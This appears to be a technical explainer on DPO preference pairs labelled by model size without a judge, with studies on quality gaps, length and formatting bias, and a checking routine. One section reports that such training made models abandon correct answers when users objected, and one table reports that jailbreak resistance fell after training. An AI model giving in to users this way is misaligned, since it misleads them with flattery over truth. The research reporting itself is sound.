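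Two teachers label the same inputs, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. The student learns only from inputs where the teachers disagree, because matching labels cancel out. On those inputs, it moves toward the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. Averaged over many inputs, the student moves along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The better teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, so this difference always points partly in the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

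The other part comes from the teachers' mistakes and can point anywhere. The student improves at first if

(c − r)(1 − s²) > s × overlap

where c, r and s are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the correct direction. A cosine of 1 means a perfect model. The overlap measures how far the teachers' mistakes push the student further into mistakes it already makes. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better.

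This is the theorem's key condition, and it usually holds when there are many dimensions, because two unrelated directions are then almost perpendicular and their overlap is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help if the space had more than 2,000 dimensions.

The theorem guarantees some improvement, but not a large one. By the paper's formulas, this student can reach an accuracy of at most about 80.2% if the three models' mistakes are completely unrelated. Training also has to stop in time, because if it continued indefinitely, the student would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers, with an accuracy of about 57%, lower than either teacher's.

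Unlike the theorem's random teachers, language models learn from much of the same text, so the small models and the policy probably share many mistakes. When the chosen response repeats one of the policy's mistakes and the rejected response doesn't, training will reinforce that mistake. The theorem makes the experimental results less surprising, but a developer still has to test whether a particular pair of models helps a particular policy.

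### How wide the quality gap has to be

Geng and colleagues also measured how the result depends on the choice of models. Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 21 possible pairs, they built a preference dataset, always marking the larger model's response as preferred, and trained the Tülu SFT model on it. To measure the quality gap between the models in a pair, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on Tülu 3's scale from 1 to 5 and took the difference between the two averages. They did not use these ratings in training.

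Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's own data fit the same pattern. Its gap and that of the best small-model dataset were both above 0.55, where almost all the datasets produced similar results, which helps explain why the two did equally well. The figure comes from one policy and one judge's scale, so another project would need to check 0.55 before using it as a target.

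With DPO, the gains grew little once the chosen responses were about as good as the policy's own. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the policy, and it helped more as that model got stronger. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than SFT on responses from the 72B model. That comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, because the policy had already been trained with SFT on responses from people and strong models.

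In one of the two kinds of failure, chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B helped less than the size of the gap predicted. When the rejected responses came from the 0.5B model, the average rose by only 2.1 points. Qwen 1.5B scores 11.4 points below the starting policy, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it is too weak. Chosen responses can apparently be somewhat worse than the policy's own, but not much worse.

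The second, more surprising failure is that training the policy to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before training. None of the other 19 combinations did this. In these two cases, the policy's probability for both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training.

DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. In the South African example, log ratios of 2 and −3 gave a loss of 0.47 at β = 0.1. Log ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, although the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start. Geng and colleagues' explanation, which they haven't tested directly, is that when both responses are much better than anything the policy usually writes, pushing both down may teach it to avoid good responses. A developer can watch for the problem by plotting the chosen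 responses' log-probability during training.

### When the larger model is worse

A size-based label treats the larger model as better at everything, and sometimes it isn't. Geng and colleagues tested how well the models refused unsafe requests and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
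|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B (chosen) | 87.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B (rejected) | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| Policy before | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Policy after Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Policy after Tülu 3's judged pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen model, so the labels favored the worse model on this quality, and the policy's score fell by 15.4 points. The labels can explain only part of the drop, because the judged pairs lowered the score by 11 points on the same prompts. Choosing Llama 3B over Llama 1B also lowered it by 8.1 points, although the larger Llama resists jailbreaks better. Geng and colleagues suspect that too few of Tülu 3's prompts bring out useful differences in safety between the models.

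Qwen 3B's responses were also shorter than Qwen 1.5B's, averaging 709 tokens against 777, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Tülu 3's chosen and rejected responses were almost equal in length, at 444 and 441 tokens. Learning to avoid endless repetition does no harm, but a policy that already avoids it gains nothing from pairs with a repetitive response. Those pairs also make the average quality gap look wider than it is on ordinary responses.

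## Checking preference pairs that no judge has scored

When a developer labels pairs by model size, marking the larger model's response as preferred, the policy can pick up the larger model's habits along with its skills. Some of these habits, such as writing long answers, are easy to measure in the pairs, but others, such as giving in to users who object, appear only in the trained model.

### Olmo 3's judged and unjudged pairs

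*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published use of preference pairs that no judge has scored alongside judged ones. For the instruction-following version of the model, the Allen Institute for AI used Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. It then added about as many pairs judged by GPT-4.1 to get a second source of preferences for general chat.

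The judged pairs took several attempts. These are results for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with three of the nine benchmarks behind the average:

| Preference data | Average | MATH | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| Judged data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| Better judge, newer response models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
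| Same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| Same, rejecting the worst response | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Unjudged pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

The first attempt replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the responses. The average didn't improve. The team suspects that nearly all the new models were good, so the chosen and rejected responses were too close in quality for the policy to learn much from the difference.

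They fixed this by making the rejected responses worse. They included responses from weak models in every set and always used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one, whereas Tulu 3 had picked at random from the lower-rated responses. Together, the two changes added 2.0 points.

The unjudged pairs helped maths much more than the judged pairs did, but they lowered the score for following explicit instructions by 4.6 points. Combining the two kinds kept the maths gain and nearly all of the instruction-following score. The combined data beat the unjudged pairs alone by 2.8 points on average, though about 70% of that came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Without that benchmark, the advantage is about one point.

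Both the judged and unjudged pairs had a length bias. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and for the unjudged pairs the figure was 564. A judge's preference for long answers isn't the only cause of this bias, since larger models also tend to write more.

For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. They applied no such limit to the other prompts because longer answers can help with reasoning. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers and scored lower on maths, but the team almost always preferred it when they tried it out.

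The shorter policy also performed better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response at that stage. A developer who compares length limits by benchmark scores straight after DPO could therefore choose the wrong limit.

### Surface features that predict the label

Length is one of many features that can reveal which model wrote a response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much any such feature gives away. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in a share p of its responses and the rejected model in a share q. Someone who looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both responses or neither have them, identifies the chosen response with

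accuracy = 1/2 + |p − q| / 2

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower it, because the same two models write every pair. The overall accuracy can also hide a problem. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in maths and fewer in chat, headings may predict almost nothing across the whole dataset but a lot within each type of prompt.

When the responses come from many models, a model that often uses bullet points has its responses chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so bullet points are a weaker predictor of which response was chosen. If a feature generally goes with quality, though, using more models doesn't remove its link to being chosen. For example, if better models usually write longer answers, the chosen responses will still tend to be longer.

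Curci and colleagues measured length in a judged dataset and in several sets of unjudged pairs with the same prompts:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The chosen and rejected OLMo 2 responses were almost the same length, but their formatting still distinguished them. On school maths questions, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash signs ranked a random chosen OLMo 2 response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so every time.

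### Why unjudged pairs helped some policies and not others

The same study found much smaller gains from unjudged pairs than Geng and colleagues had. Curci and colleagues trained six chat models with DPO, first on the judged dataset and then on the same prompts with new responses from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. The judged data improved all six on average. With the unjudged pairs, three models got worse, and the other three stayed about the same or gained much less. Using responses from other pairs of models worked little better.

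| | Geng and colleagues | Olmo 3 | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | Chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters; OLMo 2 1B, after SFT |
| Chosen over rejected | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | Several pairs, including Qwen3 32B over 0.6B |
| Average gain | 5.0 to 6.2 points | 5.7 points | −0.1 to 0.8 points, averaged over the pairs |

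One likely reason is that several of the chat models had already gone through preference training. Geng and colleagues' gains on such models were also small. But earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because the judged data did improve the same models. OLMo 2 1B, which had only been through SFT, gained 4.8 points from the judged data and nothing from the unjudged pairs.

The choice of models that wrote the responses doesn't explain the difference either. The same pairing worked for Olmo 3, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, and those responses presumably differed in length and formatting too.

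The remaining possible explanations are differences in the policies, prompts, training settings and tests. The large gains all came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had just finished SFT. Part of Olmo 3's gain from unjudged pairs came from AlpacaEval, which Curci and colleagues didn't use, and without it the gain is 3.6 points. None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown. A developer whose policy is very small, or has already had preference training, should run a trial before generating a full dataset.

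Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results to the surface features. During training, policies were about 27 points more accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses when the pairs were unjudged than when they were judged, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. This could be because the policies learned to recognise the larger model's style, or because the unjudged pairs had wider quality gaps and were easier to rank. Removing the features and training again would have been a more direct test, but the team didn't do this.

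They tested whether more variety helps by sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and taking each pair's chosen response from a higher tier than its rejected one, without a judge. Using these pairs instead of pairs from just two models raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. The gain rose slightly for a third policy and not at all for Mistral 7B. All of these gains were well below those from the judged data.

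### A habit that no pair shows

A developer can measure length and formatting in the pairs themselves. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a side effect of Olmo 3's data that such checks would miss. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. The user then objected with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." They measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

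| Olmo 3 7B | Gave in |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| After DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| After DPO on unjudged pairs only | 38.1% |

The pattern was similar for Tülu 3. Its original judged pairs lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen3 32B's responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

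Olmo 3's preference data contains almost no examples of a model appearing to give in to the user. Only 4% of the data has more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 check every pair, and it found agreement with the user's opinions in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, that response was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so at face value, training on these labels would discourage flattery.

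The proposed cause is the difference between the two models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, the reward that best predicts the labels under the Bradley-Terry model is

reward(y) = ln( P(y from the chosen model) / P(y from the rejected model) )

A response gets a high reward if it is typical of the larger model and untypical of the smaller one, whether or not it is better. Giving in is over 20 times as common in Qwen3 32B as in the smaller model, which corresponds to a reward of about 3.1. DPO trains the policy towards this reward on ordinary prompts, and the policy apparently also learns the larger model's behaviour in situations the prompts didn't cover.

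To test this, Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 15 combinations of models. The log of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the policy gave in. Some of the combinations:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model gave in | Rejected model gave in | Policy gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 6.7% | 0.6% | 28.0% |
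| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

Qwen3 4B gave in less often than the policy did before training, yet training on its responses more than doubled the rate at which the policy gave in. DPO moved the policy well beyond the chosen responses, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings. With OLMo 2, the larger of the two models gave in less often and the policy's rate hardly changed, so the size of the chosen model doesn't by itself explain the increase.

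Training on unjudged pairs does not always make models agree with users more. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo 3 SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, so the rate could hardly rise. Tülu 3's rate could have risen, but the unjudged pairs lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7%. The drop fits the theory, because Qwen3 0.6B gives in to such objections slightly more often than Qwen3 32B does. All the trained policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study tested only factual multiple-choice questions.

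To find the worst pairs, the researchers looked for those whose effect on the model's internal activations resembled the change that DPO had produced. Removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect on the rate. Changing the algorithm didn't help either, since six other preference-training methods produced rates at least as high as DPO's. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21.3%.

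Using fewer pairs limits the problem. The policy gave in 14.3% of the time after training on 10,000 random unjudged pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. But with fewer pairs, the policy also learns less of what the developer wants. In Olmo 3's own tests, scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 unjudged pairs, while scores on competition maths were still rising.

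### Reasoning pairs and correct answers

Olmo 3 also has a version that reasons at length before answering. No judge scored any of its preference data, because the team found too few open reasoning models to supply a varied set of responses. But maths problems have known answers, so checking whether the chosen response is right and the rejected one wrong looks like a good substitute for a judge.

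Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that this check covers only part of what a policy learns. They had Nemotron 4B write right and wrong solutions to the same 3,500 maths problems, then trained Nemotron 8B with DPO on every combination of right and wrong for the preferred and rejected solutions. Training the policy to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised its maths score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Preferring one wrong solution to another helped least, but still raised the score to 71.9%. Even preferring wrong solutions to right ones gave a small gain.

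This experiment only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. If that were true, preferring wrong solutions should have done harm, because right solutions usually contain better reasoning. Part of the gain may come from something that all four datasets share. The differences are also small enough that some could be due to chance.

Their other experiments are better evidence. GPT-OSS-120B rated solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before. The rejected solutions always came from s1 3B, a small reasoning model. When the chosen solutions came from s1 32B instead of s1 7B, the average gap in step coherence between the chosen and rejected solutions rose from 0.96 to 2.0 points. The policy's scores on science and coding also rose, but its maths scores changed little.

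Lee, Zhou and colleagues then kept only the pairs with the widest gaps. On hard maths problems, training on 5,000 of these worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by. The main comparison was with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so some of the reduction may have been possible however the pairs were chosen. For reasoning data, it is still worth having a judge rate the steps in a sample as well as checking the final answers.

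### A checking routine

A developer can find most of these problems by judging a few hundred pairs, but habits like giving in require tests on the models themselves:

1. Before generating the dataset, run both source models through tests of any behaviour that matters, such as giving in to objections, resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmless requests.
2. Generate about 100 pairs for each main type of prompt.
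3. Have a judge compare each pair in both orders, without seeing the label, and rate each response separately.
4. For each type of prompt, calculate how often the judge agrees with the label, the average quality gap, and how often and by how much the chosen response is longer. Count common formatting features too.
5. Fix what the sample reveals, generate the remaining pairs and train the policy.
6. Run the tests from step 1 on the policy before and after training.

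For 500 pairs, step 3 costs less than $50 with GPT-5.6 Sol at the standard rate, assuming 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call. Suppose it gives these invented results:

| Type of prompt | Judge agrees with label | Quality gap (1–5 scale) | Chosen is longer | Accuracy of best formatting feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 85% | 0.9 | 84% | 62% |
| Maths | 88% | 1.3 | 54% | 91% |
| Coding | 82% | 1.0 | 58% | 57% |
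| Factual questions | 79% | 0.7 | 51% | 55% |
| Unsafe requests | 49% | 0.0 | 50% | 56% |

The average agreement is 77%, close to the 80.5% that Geng and colleagues found for their successful pairs. But the labels for unsafe requests are no better than chance. The developer should have a judge or people label those pairs, or leave them out. With 100 pairs per type, chance can move an agreement figure by 7 to 10 points, so the differences between the other four rows mean little.

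The 85% agreement for chat may be too high, since the judge could be matching the labels only because it also favors long answers. Recalculating agreement on pairs whose two responses are similar in length would test this. If agreement stays high, a length limit like Olmo 3's removes the bias and keeps good labels. If it drops to near 50%, the labels mostly reflect length, and using different source models would be a better fix.

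For maths, the problem is formatting, since one model may put its final answer in bold while the other doesn't. Asking both models for the same answer format may be enough to fix this, and drawing responses from more models should also help.

In step 1, the ratio between the two models' rates matters more than the difference. A habit that appears in 9% of the larger model's responses and 0.5% of the smaller one's is a greater risk than one that appears in 60% and 50%. Measuring low rates requires a large test, though, because 0.5% of 1,000 responses is only five.

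These habits can go undetected in small training runs. Olmo 3's rate of giving in rose by less than 2 points after training on 10,000 unjudged pairs, but by almost 15 after 50,000. A developer should therefore repeat the behaviour tests on the fully trained policy, even if the results of a pilot run looked fine.

If the policy has picked up a habit from the pairs, replacing one of the source models may help. Pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 14B's raised the rate of giving in by only about 3 points. But two models with similar habits are often close in quality too, and Geng and colleagues found that pairs from two strong models could make a policy worse. Adding judged pairs is safer but less effective. Olmo 3's full mixture, which has about as many judged pairs as unjudged ones, still raised the rate by roughly three quarters as much as the unjudged pairs did alone.
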